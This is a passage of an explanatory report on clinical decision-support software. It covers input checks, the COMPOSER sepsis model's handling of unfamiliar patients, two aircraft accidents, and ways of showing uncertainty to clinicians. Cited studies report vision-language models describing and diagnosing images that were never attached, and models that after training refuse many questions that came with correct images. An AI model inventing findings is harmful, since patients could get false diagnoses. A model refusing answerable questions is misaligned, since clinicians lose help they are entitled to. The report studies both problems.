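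Most faults belong to one of the groups in the table. The checks are usually simple, but deciding what the software should do when a value fails one is harder, because every check also flags some correct values.

| Fault | Check | Typical false flag | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | List of the values each output needs | A test the doctor had no reason to order | Name the gap; withhold any output that depends on it |
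| Impossible value | Physical limits, allowed units and formats | A real extreme, such as deep hypothermia, if the limits are too narrow | Block the value and ask for a new measurement |
| Implausible value | Comparison with the patient's earlier values and with similar patients | A patient who has suddenly become very ill | Ask the operator to confirm |
| Stale value | Time of measurement against a maximum age for that quantity | A value that hardly changes, such as height | Proceed and show the age, or ask for a new measurement |
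| Wrong unit | Ratio to the expected value close to a conversion factor | A real change of about that size | Ask, and offer the converted value |
| Wrong patient | Identity on the sample or image against the chart; age, sex, blood group | A changed surname | Block until someone confirms the identity |
| Sensors in conflict | Difference above a limit for longer than a set time | A brief disturbance, or sensors in different places | Show both values; stop automatic actions that rely on them |
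| Unfamiliar case | Distance from the data used to build the system | A rare patient whose data are all correct | Withhold the score and ask the operator to judge |

Software should block a value only when no real patient could have it. A sepsis alert exists to catch very abnormal readings, and a rule that discards every heart rate above 180 as a measurement error would stop the alert from firing for some of the sickest people in the department. When a value is improbable but possible, the software should ask the user to confirm it, which takes a few seconds and leaves the decision to someone who can look at the patient. When a fault hardly affects the output, the software can proceed and show a warning.

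As with alerts, most of these flags can be false when errors are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 weights is wrong, and a check flags 90% of the wrong weights and 1% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 weights, it will flag 9 wrong ones and about 100 correct ones, so a nurse will find about one mistake for every 12 questions she answers about weight. Each question therefore has to be quick to answer, and only checks that are almost never wrong should stop her work.

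Missing and stale values are easy to overlook because software often fills them in. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, carries the last measurement forward from hour to hour, and where there is no measurement yet it uses an average. It also gives old values less influence. Shashikumar and colleagues multiply each value by a weight that depends on its age in hours, d:

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a² × d ÷ 24)))

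The model learns a separate parameter a for each kind of measurement. A new value has a weight of 1, which falls to 0.54 after a day and 0.09 after three days if a is 1. Since the model expresses each value as a distance from the average, an old value moves toward the average as its weight falls. This is a sensible way to calculate, but the nurse cannot see the adjustment. If the man's lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, was dangerously high three days ago and nobody has repeated the test, the model treats it as close to average for its patients. A note that the lactate result is 72 hours old would give her a reason to repeat the test.

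Data from the wrong patient are harder to catch with rules that check single values, because each value is real and probably plausible. A blood sample labeled with another patient's name can pass every range check. Only comparing identities, or finding a mismatch in something stable such as blood group, can expose the error.

### A weight in pounds

Suppose the man weighs 80 kg, or 176 pounds. A relative gives his weight in pounds, and someone types 176 into a field for kilograms. The software also suggests a first dose of fluid for sepsis at 30 millilitres per kilogram, so it would suggest 5.3 litres instead of 2.4.

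The hospital's range rule accepts adult weights from 25 to 350 kg and lets the entry through. A narrower range would not be a good remedy, since some patients do weigh 176 kg. The next check compares the entry with his last recorded weight, which was 79 kg three months ago. The new figure is 2.23 times the old one, and a kilogram is 2.205 pounds. A rule that flags any ratio between 2.0 and 2.4 would catch the mistake even if his real weight had changed by almost 9% in either direction. (The reverse mistake, kilograms in a field for pounds, gives ratios near 0.45.)

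If the patient has never been to this hospital, the software can check his weight against his height. At 1.75 m, a weight of 176 kg gives a body mass index of 57, and 80 kg gives 26. This is weaker evidence, because a few patients do have an index of 57, and the height could be wrong too.

Neither comparison proves that the new entry is the mistake. The old weight may be wrong, or may belong to someone else. The software should therefore not convert 176 to 80 by itself. If the man really weighed 176 kg, a silent correction would cut his fluid by more than half. The software should instead hold the dose and show this message: "Weight 176 kg is more than twice the last weight (79 kg in July). Was it in pounds? 176 lb = 80 kg. Fluid dose on hold." The nurse can then confirm the unit or weigh him.

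The hold should apply only to outputs that use the weight. COMPOSER's sepsis risk score would still be valid, because weight is not one of the 40 variables used to calculate it. A message that said only "data error" might lead the nurse to disregard a correct sepsis alert.

### How COMPOSER identifies unfamiliar patients

Rules like these check one or two values at a time. A patient's record can pass them all and still contain a combination of values unlike any in the training data, or so many missing values that the model relies mostly on averages. COMPOSER handles such patients with conformal prediction, which ranks a new case against stored cases by how unusual it is.

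Each hour, a neural network condenses the patient's measurements into 40 numbers. The developers had already stored two sets of these condensed records from their training patients, one for patients with sepsis and one for patients without it. They left out records that had too many gaps or on which the model was badly wrong. They set both limits to favour catching sepsis over avoiding false alarms.

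The software compares the new record with every record in a set. For each pair it calculates the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists of numbers have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It adds up the similarities and reverses the sign, so that a high total means a strange record. Every stored record gets a total in the same way. The software can then work out where the new patient ranks:

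p = stored records at least as strange as the new one ÷ all stored records in the set

If p is 0.05 or less, the patient does not fit the set. Suppose each set holds 1,000 records, and 30 of the septic records and 120 of the non-septic records are at least as strange as the man's. His p is 0.03 for the septic set, which he does not fit, and 0.12 for the non-septic set, which he does fit. COMPOSER calculates his risk because he fits at least one set. Fitting the non-septic set means only that the model has a basis for estimating his risk, not that the risk is low. If a patient fits neither set, COMPOSER outputs "indeterminate" instead of a risk score.

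With the 5% cut-off, a new record from the same population as a stored set will fail to fit that set about 5% of the time. In the tests, however, between 14% and 25% of all patient-hours were indeterminate, probably because the stored sets contain selected records that are tidier than those of typical patients. The rate was highest for intensive care patients without sepsis, at 25% to 28% of hours, and lowest for emergency patients with sepsis, at 7% to 10%.

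Range rules, such as one that rejects a reading of 73 °C, are still needed because the ranking has two weaknesses that they don't share. Cosine similarity compares proportions and ignores size, so doubling every number in a condensed record would not change how familiar it seems. The network may also condense an impossible reading into something that resembles an ordinary patient.

### What the indeterminate result did to alarms and missed cases

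Shashikumar and colleagues report that COMPOSER gave 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than comparison models. In intensive care at a second hospital, an ordinary neural network with the same inputs gave 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour and COMPOSER gave 0.043. In a 20-bed unit, that is a drop from about six an hour to fewer than one. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the indeterminate result, because COMPOSER differs from the ordinary network in other ways, such as its treatment of old values.

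The figures for the ordinary network are also inconsistent. Its specificity in that unit was 67%, and about 3% of patient-hours were septic. Even if it had flagged every septic hour, at most 9% of its alerts would have been true, but the paper gives a positive predictive value of 23%. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the researchers calculated them on different bases, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

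Compared with Epic's sepsis alert, which the first hospital was using at the time, COMPOSER had 78% fewer false alarms in intensive care. In the emergency department, its false alarm rate was only slightly lower, at 0.047 per patient-hour against 0.05, but its alerts came earlier. The median alert there came 2.1 hours before the order for antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's.

The risk of an indeterminate result is that a patient with sepsis gets no score. Typically, 1.1% of patients with sepsis were indeterminate in every hour of the period in which an alert would have counted as correct. At the second hospital's emergency department, which had 14,454 patients with sepsis, that rate would be about 160 people. COMPOSER raised at least one alert in that period for 90.5% to 95.6% of emergency patients with sepsis, so most of the missed patients had scores that were too low. The tests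 also excluded anyone with no heart rate or blood pressure reading before the first prediction, so they do not cover the records with the least data.

The 2025 version, COMPOSER-LLM, addresses a different kind of uncertainty. It treats patients as "uncertain" if their risk score is between 0.5 and 0.75, close to the alert threshold, even if their data are complete and ordinary. Scores above 0.75 still trigger an alert. For scores within the range, a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, searches the patient's notes for signs and symptoms, and a separate calculation ranks the possible diagnoses. The nurse gets an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model also finds a suspicion of bacterial infection.

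*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that, in tests on past emergency visits, COMPOSER had a positive predictive value of 52.9% with the language model and 22.6% without it. Sensitivity was almost the same (72.1% and 72.9%). Results were similar in six weeks of live operation in 2024. Two of the researchers, both clinicians, then reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so many of these alerts were still worth checking. When the language model judged sepsis from the notes alone, it caught only 34.4% of cases, which suggests that the combination matters more than the language model does.

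None of this detects a wrong input. If the notes belong to another patient, the language model helps rank diagnoses for that person. A nurse who reads "uncertain" also has to know what kind of doubt it means. She should reconsider the diagnosis if the risk is borderline, but check the data first if the record is unfamiliar or incomplete.

### Two aircraft accidents

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French investigation authority, ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became wrong, the autopilot disconnected and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand. Within about a minute they had climbed too steeply and the aircraft was stalling,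 meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The flight computers had detected the inconsistent speeds and rejected them. But the messages on the display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and of some automatic protections, without identifying the speed readings as the cause. The crew never connected the messages with the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed. The messages also replaced one another quickly, and reading them took attention away from flying.

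The stall warning failed in a different way. It depends on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the sensors for this angle need a minimum airflow to work. To prevent false warnings, the designers made the system treat the angle as invalid whenever all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, which never happens in a normal flight. In this stall, the measured speeds fell below this threshold, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalling, and it then started and stopped repeatedly. A pilot who correctly lowered the nose could have raised the measured speed above 60 knots and set the warning off again.

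Silence could therefore mean that the aircraft was flying normally or that the system had no valid reading. BEA thinks the interruptions may have made the situation much harder for the captain to understand, but it does not claim that they caused the accident. The crew had never mentioned the warning even while it was sounding, and by the time the captain returned to the cockpit it was probably too late to recover. BEA recommended that the European regulator review how the warning works at very low measured speeds and study a dedicated warning for when the computers have detected this kind of fault.

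The recordings also show how pilots can respond when two sources conflict. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that shows the pilot where to steer, disappeared when the speeds became invalid and reappeared when the conditions for displaying it were met again. At one point the bars directed the pilot to raise the nose, while the stall warning required him to lower it. BEA considers it likely that the bars influenced the pilot at the controls, partly because their return suggested that they were valid again. He may also have believed that the aircraft was too fast. He reduced thrust and raised the nose, as if to correct excessive speed, and at another moment applied full thrust, as if to recover from a stall. Meanwhile, the other pilot switched his colleague's display to a different source of speed data just before the original source became valid again, which prolonged the false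 reading.

Much of this is conjecture about what two men were thinking, and it comes from one flight. But other crews had behaved similarly in earlier incidents with faulty speed readings at cruising altitude. The stall warning had sounded briefly in turbulence, and pilots tended to dismiss it as false. This crew did not react when the warning first sounded, and BEA concludes that other crews might not either.

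The Boeing 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but many cockpits had no working alert for when the two disagreed. MCAS, an automatic system that pushes the nose down when the angle seems too high, relied on only one sensor at a time, according to FlightGlobal. An "AOA Disagree" alert should have appeared whenever the sensors differed by at least 10° for 10 seconds, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. FlightGlobal reports that on the Lion Air flight that crashed on 29 October 2018, the sensors were 21° apart and the crew had no such alert. An Ethiopian Airlines crash the following March also involved MCAS and faulty sensor data, and 346 people died in the two accidents.

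Some airlines believed they had the alert. According to AirlineRatings' *Boeing knew of 737 MAX indicator problem in 2017*, Southwest said that Boeing's documents described the alert as working and that the airline learned otherwise only after the Lion Air crash. A pilot who expects an alert when the sensors disagree will take its absence as evidence that they agree, so an alert that does not work is worse than one known to be missing.

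The alert probably would not have saved either aircraft. Aviation Today (2019) reports that a Boeing review board did not consider its absence a safety issue, and that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rated the risk as low but said earlier notice from Boeing would have helped prevent confusion. Southwest told Fortune (2019) that the light is only advisory and that its pilots would concentrate on more urgent warnings. Boeing and Southwest both had an interest in playing the matter down, but Southwest's point is reasonable. The alert does not show which sensor is wrong or that MCAS is acting on the faulty reading, so it would be of little use to a pilot fighting the controls.

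When two sensors disagree, comparing them does not show which one is faulty. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but the vote can fail if the same problem affects several sensors. The Airbus A330, for example, measured its airspeed with three probes, and ice can block several at once. The majority value is then wrong, or there is no value left to trust. Sensors that fail for different reasons are a better check than extra copies of the same sensor.

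Both accidents support giving invalid inputs their own signal in any life-critical system. A warning that is either on or off cannot show that the system has no valid reading, and the A330's designers in effect assigned that case to "off". The warning needs a third state that identifies the faulty input and the outputs that depend on it. The system should also show whether it is comparing its sensors, so that the operator can distinguish sensors that agree from a comparison that is not running. Similarly, when COMPOSER labels a patient indeterminate, the chart should show that label instead of just showing no alert.

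### Language models and images that are missing or wrong

Language models that can interpret images sometimes answer questions about an image that nobody has attached. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about images in 20 categories, including medicine, but left out the images. They counted an answer as a "mirage" if it described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and each produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that researchers commonly use in such tests, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

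Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose chest X-rays, brain scans, heart tracings, tissue slides and photographs of skin without providing any images, 200 times for each type. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but the model diagnosed disease more often, including heart attacks and melanoma. If a photograph of a mole fails to upload, the patient may therefore still get a diagnosis of skin cancer.

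Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal that a model's images are missing. Across six widely used sets of questions, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when they had no images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average because it had learned patterns in how people write the questions. A confidence score would not reveal the missing images either, since such a model can still be well calibrated on the test.

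Developers of a hospital system can prevent the simplest form of this error without changing the model. Ordinary software can check that a file is attached, opens and isn't blank, and stop the request if any check fails. It should report the problem to the model as well as the user. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell, so the model evidently answers differently when told that an image is missing.

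An image of the wrong thing is harder to catch. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) argue that models answer anyway because their training never includes questions with missing or mismatched images. They included each training question four times: with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field, and a wrong image from another field. For the last three, the correct answer was to decline.

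They applied this to ten openly available models in 15 training runs and tested each on 1,000 new questions. The models gave mirages for 45% to 88% of the invalid images before training and for 3% to 18% after. The averages over four runs with one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, show where the remaining errors are.

| Image shown with the question | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
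| Black | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Needless refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Training did least to reduce the most dangerous mistake in a hospital, which is accepting a wrong image from the same field, such as another patient's chest X-ray. After training, the model still answered about one in four such images as if they were the right ones. Real mix-ups may be even harder to detect. The wrong images in the test almost never showed what the question asked about, but two patients' chest X-rays can both show a heart and lungs, and the images may not show whose they are. Only checking the patient's identity against the label on the scan can confirm that.

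Training can also make models refuse questions they should answer. In one run, another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44% of questions that came with the correct image after training, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. Ahmed and colleagues could reduce needless refusals afterwards by adjusting how readily a model declines, but this led to more mirages. Their measurements are approximate because another language model judged most of the answers. It counted too many as mirages compared with human judges, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

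Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on correct images alone made it worse, and it produced mirages for 96% of invalid images. Adding black images to the training data fixed the problem only for black images. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about a correct image left the rate at 77%, and teaching it to reject false claims about a correct image left it at 74%. A model that has learned to decline one kind of faulty input may not decline another, so developers have to test each kind separately.

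A hospital that cannot retrain a model can still change the model's instructions. When Ahmed and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain if the image did not support an answer, mirages fell to 7%, but the model also refused 38% of the questions with a correct image. When they told it to classify first whether the image supported the question, mirages fell below 1%, but needless refusals rose to 71%. At that rate, a radiologist would soon learn to ignore the refusals. If the model were told to ask for a specific missing item, such as a second view or the patient's age, the operator would know what to provide, but the model would still have to recognise correctly that the item was missing.

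In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages inside two open models. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity during answers to questions with an image present, and labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave much the same answer without the image. On radiology questions, the best classifiers told the two kinds of answer apart with up to 97% accuracy when given a matched pair of answers to differently worded versions of one question. A hospital would have only a single answer, and in that case simple classifiers using the same internal signals were 72% to 75% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The labels are also indirect, since a model that used the image properly may also have guessed the right answer without it.

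## Choosing the words, numbers and layout of the signal

Once a system has a reliable confidence score and has checked its inputs, its designers have to decide what the operator sees. They can show the same estimate as a number, a word, a colour or a short list, and people respond differently to each. Suppose software that reads chest X-rays suggests pneumonia, and its suggestions at this level of confidence are right 80% of the time.

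| Form | Example | What it conveys | How people misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Confidence 80%" | An exact estimate | As the patient's risk, or the software's overall accuracy |
| Natural frequency | "Right in 8 of 10 such cases" | The estimate and the group it refers to | As a record of ten actual patients |
| Verbal label | "Probably pneumonia" | A rough level | Each reader attaches a different number to the word |
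| Colour band | Amber | A range of scores that the software treats alike | As a measure of danger |
| Interval | "70% to 88%" | How firm the estimate is | As the range of outcomes among patients |
| Prediction set | "Pneumonia or heart failure" | Which answers remain possible | As a complete list, or as equally likely answers |

A percentage is exact and compact, but readers tend to assume it is accurate, as most people did with the miscalibrated scores in Li and colleagues' experiment.

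Natural frequencies help most when readers have to combine several rates. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, asked 48 physicians how likely a disease was after a positive test. The physicians got 10% of the problems right when given probabilities and 46% when given counts of patients. A display that already gives the final figure spares the operator this calculation, so natural frequencies probably help less there. A phrase such as "8 of 10 such cases" still has an advantage over "80%", because it prompts the operator to ask which cases are meant.

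Words are quick to read but vague. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested the terms that climate reports use for probability, such as "very likely", on people in 24 countries. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, and they understood them better when a numerical range appeared next to the word. A nurse who reads "sepsis likely" could make the same mistake, and adding a numerical range should help there too. Labels are also persuasive even when they are wrong, as in the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues.

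Colour bands exaggerate some differences between scores and hide others. If green starts at 80%, scores of 79% and 81% look different while 81% and 99% look the same. Coarse steps may still suit people who only need to choose between a few actions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Zhao and colleagues that displays with ordered levels of uncertainty helped people judge when to use a model. The greater danger is that red already means "urgent" in a hospital, so an operator may take a red score as a warning about the patient when it means the model's confidence is low. About one man in twelve has some difficulty telling red from green, so every colour needs a word or a shape beside it.

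Confidence intervals confuse even researchers. *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014) reports that 120 researchers accepted, on average, more than three of six false statements about a confidence interval. An interval is worth showing if it could change the decision, as with the head-injury estimate that might range from 8% to 89%. In that case, a sentence such as "too few similar patients for a reliable estimate" would probably help a clinician more than the two numbers.

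### Building a prediction set by hand

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Developers can build one around almost any model that gives a probability for each answer.

Suppose a model assigns confused elderly patients to one of four causes, and the hospital wants lists that contain the true cause 90% of the time. The developers take 99 past patients whose cause is known and whose records they did not use to build the model. For each patient they compute a strangeness score:

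strangeness = 1 − probability the model gave to the true cause

A strangeness score near 0 means that the model gave the true cause a high probability, and a score near 1 means that it gave the true cause a low probability. The developers sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. That score, say 0.80, becomes the cut-off. For a new patient, the software calculates a strangeness score for each possible cause and lists the causes that score at or below the cut-off. COMPOSER's check for unfamiliar patients ranks cases in a similar way but uses a different measure of strangeness.

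| Possible cause | Model's probability | Strangeness | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection | 55% | 0.45 | Yes |
| Pneumonia | 25% | 0.75 | Yes |
| Stroke | 12% | 0.88 | No |
| Drug reaction | 8% | 0.92 | No |

The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 old ones, the score of his true cause is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are ranked. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than the 90th smallest old score, so the true cause is in the list. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model needs longer lists to reach 90%.

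A list can also be empty. With a cut-off of 0.40, a cause would need a probability of at least 60% to be listed, and none of this patient's possible causes reaches that. An empty space on the screen might look like good news, so the software should show a message such as "no reliable suggestion" instead.

### What the 90% refers to

The 90% is an average over patients, and the rate for a particular patient can be quite different. If the model's probabilities in the table are well calibrated, the chance that this man's list contains the true cause is 55% + 25% = 80%. With the same method and the same 90% target, a patient with a 97% probability of pneumonia would get a list containing only pneumonia, which would have a 97% chance of being right.

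Even specialists can confuse how often sets contain the true disease across many patients with the probability that one patient's set does. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose set at the 95% level contains diseases B and D, and says he has one of the two "with 95% probability". A doctor who believed that might stop looking for anything else. A safer wording would be "lists like this contain the true cause in 95 of 100 patients", preferably with the model's probability next to each disease.

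As with calibration, lists can work well on average but badly for one group of cases. If the lists contain the correct answer in 95% of 900 easy cases but only 45% of 100 hard ones, where an operator most needs them, their coverage (the share that contain the correct answer) is still 90% overall. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) describes a standard method that met its overall coverage target on images of abdominal organs, but listed more than one organ for only 10 of 17,778 images and had too little coverage where the model was least certain.

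Similarly, a method could leave a disease that affects 1% of patients out of every list and lose only one percentage point of coverage. Calculating a separate cut-off for each disease from patients who had it can prevent this, but a 90% target requires at least nine such patients per disease. With fewer, the required position in the sorted scores does not exist, so the disease must go in every list to keep the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) proposes two compromises. The first divides the model's probability for each answer by how common that answer is, which makes rare answers easier to include. The second sets each cut-off between the general one and the separate one. With a 90% target, this second method guarantees only 80% overall coverage, although coverage stayed close to the target in tests on plant and animal photographs.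 A hospital might accept longer lists for a few diseases that are dangerous to miss and use the general cut-off for the rest.

The 90% is also an average over all the samples of past patients that the developers might have drawn. They drew only one, so their system's true coverage can differ from 90%, and it tends to differ more when the sample is small. With 99 patients, the long-run coverage will typically lie between about 84% and 95%. With nine patients the guarantee is the same, but about one system in seven would have a coverage below 80%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual statement that the guarantee holds for any sample size may encourage clinicians to rely on samples that are too small. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*,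 a study of patients with advanced lung cancer, for example, presents validity "at any sample size" as an advantage.

Meeting the target does not make a list useful. Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026), in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, built sets with a 90% target for four tasks in breast and lung cancer, and average coverage was between 90% and 93%. For one breast cancer marker with three possible classes, the sets contained two classes on average. Two classes picked at random would contain the right one 67% of the time, so the list narrows things down only modestly. Hu and colleagues also report that the sets "rescued" the true answer in 73% to 87% of cases where the model's first choice was wrong. This sounds like additional good news, but it follows from the other figures:

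rescue rate = (coverage − accuracy) ÷ (1 − accuracy)

For the site of a lung biopsy, accuracy was 46% and coverage 93%, which gives a rescue rate of 87%. At a given coverage, a less accurate model has a higher rescue rate, so a buyer should not count a high rate in a model's favor.

Comparing a prediction set with the labels experts chose is a more demanding test than checking whether it contains the true class. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for cervical cell images with the sets of labels several experts had given the same images. The prediction sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes as well.

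### What people do with prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lists of possible answers help people decide. The study had 450 participants and three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. For each task, one group worked without the model's help, one saw the model's three most likely answers, and one saw a prediction set, a list whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

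People with prediction sets were more accurate in all three tasks than people who always saw three answers. In the emotion task they got 59.1% right, against 55.4%. The sets were shorter on average and varied in length, so the experiment cannot separate the value of a short list from the value of seeing how unsure the model is. Length does seem to matter. Accuracy in the emotion task was 56.9% with a version of the method that produced slightly longer sets (2.77 answers on average instead of 2.49). People did about equally well with sets of a given length in both versions, but the version with longer sets produced fewer single-answer sets, where people do best. Neither prediction sets nor fixed-length lists consistently saved time.

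In the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, and participants would have done better to accept it every time than to choose from the list. The same was true of the task with names, but not of the one with photographs. A hospital should therefore compare a prediction set with a single suggestion and a confidence score, a comparison this experiment did not include.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to choose one of 1,000 labels for each photograph. Participants saw either no suggestion, the model's best guess with its probability, its ten best guesses with their probabilities, or a prediction set designed to contain the correct label 95% of the time, shown without probabilities. Each person labelled 4 ordinary images and 12 that the researchers had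 altered with blur, snow or frost to make them unlike the training data.

For ordinary images that were hard for the model, short sets seemed to help. With sets of about 8 labels, people got 74% right, compared with 65% for ten guesses and 56% for one, although the margins of error overlap. With sets of about 50 labels, accuracy fell to 53%. (The paper's running text gives smaller set sizes, but its tables list those sizes for the easy images.) For spoiled images that were still easy for the model, people did best with the single guess (90% right) and worst with the sets (80%).

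The results for the hard spoiled images are the most relevant to an operator with an unfamiliar case.

| Hard, unfamiliar images | No suggestion | Best guess | Ten guesses | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of about 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Sets of about 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

In the first row, the set was clearly the best aid. In the second, people shown a set of 91 labels did no better than people given no suggestion, and people shown the shorter displays did worse. The model's ten guesses contained the right label for only 20% of those images, yet participants kept choosing from them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it might be better to withhold suggestions in such cases.

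The 95% guarantee does not apply to images unlike those used to set the cut-off. In the experiment, the sets still contained the right label for about 90% of the hard spoiled images, because they grew much longer. A hospital cannot count on this, because with another kind of unfamiliar input, a model could be confidently wrong and produce a short, wrong list. The separate check for unfamiliar inputs is therefore still necessary.

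Lists of possible answers, called prediction sets, can help some groups of people more than others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, found this inequality in further experiments, and found that giving every group the same coverage made it worse. This is probably because a group on which the model does poorly needs longer lists to reach the same coverage, and longer lists are less helpful. Making the lists equally long for all groups reduced the inequality, but the true answer may then be missing more often for some groups. In a hospital, that could be a bad trade-off if the missing answer is a dangerous disease.

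None of these participants were professionals working in their own field. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a set is not clearly defined, whereas calibrated probabilities can be used directly in a decision. A doctor who knows that pneumonia is three times as likely as heart failure can weigh the treatments accordingly, but a set containing both diseases does not give her their relative likelihood. A set is easier to interpret when the question is yes-or-no. If it contains both "will respond to treatment" and "will not respond", the measurements are not enough to predict which will happen. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* recommends monitoring such patients more closely or doing further tests, and not changing their treatment because of that result.

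A sensible display would probably list a few answers from most to least likely, with the probability of each. If the list were too long to check, it would probably show a message that the system has no useful suggestion instead. None of these studies tested that exact combination.

### Hedges and highlighted doubt in written answers

Language models can express doubt in the answer itself, but *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that they seldom did so unprompted, even when they were wrong. When the researchers told them to express their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were incorrect. (These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones state their confidence more accurately, at least on multiple-choice questions.) In the paper's experiments with people, participants relied heavily on the answers whether or not the wording marked them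 as certain.

The wording of an expression of uncertainty can affect how people use an AI's answers. In a study by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a language model. When the model's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe this experiment as showing no gain in accuracy, but Kim and colleagues report one.

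In Poelitz and colleagues' own experiment, people caught more of an AI system's errors when its messages were precise and hedged the wrong answers. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges from a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI system, out of that person's sight, picks one from 24 similar pieces. The participants judged whether the system had picked the right piece. With the system's original messages, which often just repeated the instruction, they accepted 78% of the wrong picks and could not tell right picks from wrong ones. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and added a hedge to wrong picks, they accepted 36% of the wrong picks and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

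The researchers placed those hedges knowing which picks were wrong, so the 36% is the best that hedging could achieve. They also tried placing hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which separated right from wrong picks only slightly better than chance (an AUC of about 0.55). Hedges placed that way could do more harm than good, because people defer to a hedge wherever it appears. This protects them when the hedged answer is wrong but makes them lose good advice when it is right. Developers should therefore measure how well a model's confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones before they let it hedge.

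A precise description is useful even without a confidence score. If the software displays "2.4 litres, calculated for 80 kg" instead of "Fluid dose calculated", a nurse can notice a wrong weight without any warning.

A long answer may be reliable in one part and doubtful in another, so it may help to mark the doubtful parts. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people without medical training. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four of them. One group saw only the model's answers. A second also saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step, and the fourth saw individual words shaded red, darker for less certain ones. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

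Accuracy was similar across the groups, at 62% to 66%, but behaviour differed. People who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often than those with no uncertainty display (73% against 67%). People who saw the diagram searched the web less often (on 25% of questions against 34%) and were less confident in their own answers. A single score for the whole answer also lowered this confidence but had no clear effect on agreement or checking.

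More detail about uncertainty therefore didn't make people more careful. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking outside sources, which would be a serious drawback on a ward. The shading may have reassured people because most words had little of it, but that is a guess. The shading came from token probabilities, while the other scores were the model's own statements, and nobody had calibrated either. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the quality of the scores rather than their placement. Until someone repeats the test with calibrated scores and professional users, a hospital has little reason to shade individual words.

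### What an error report should contain

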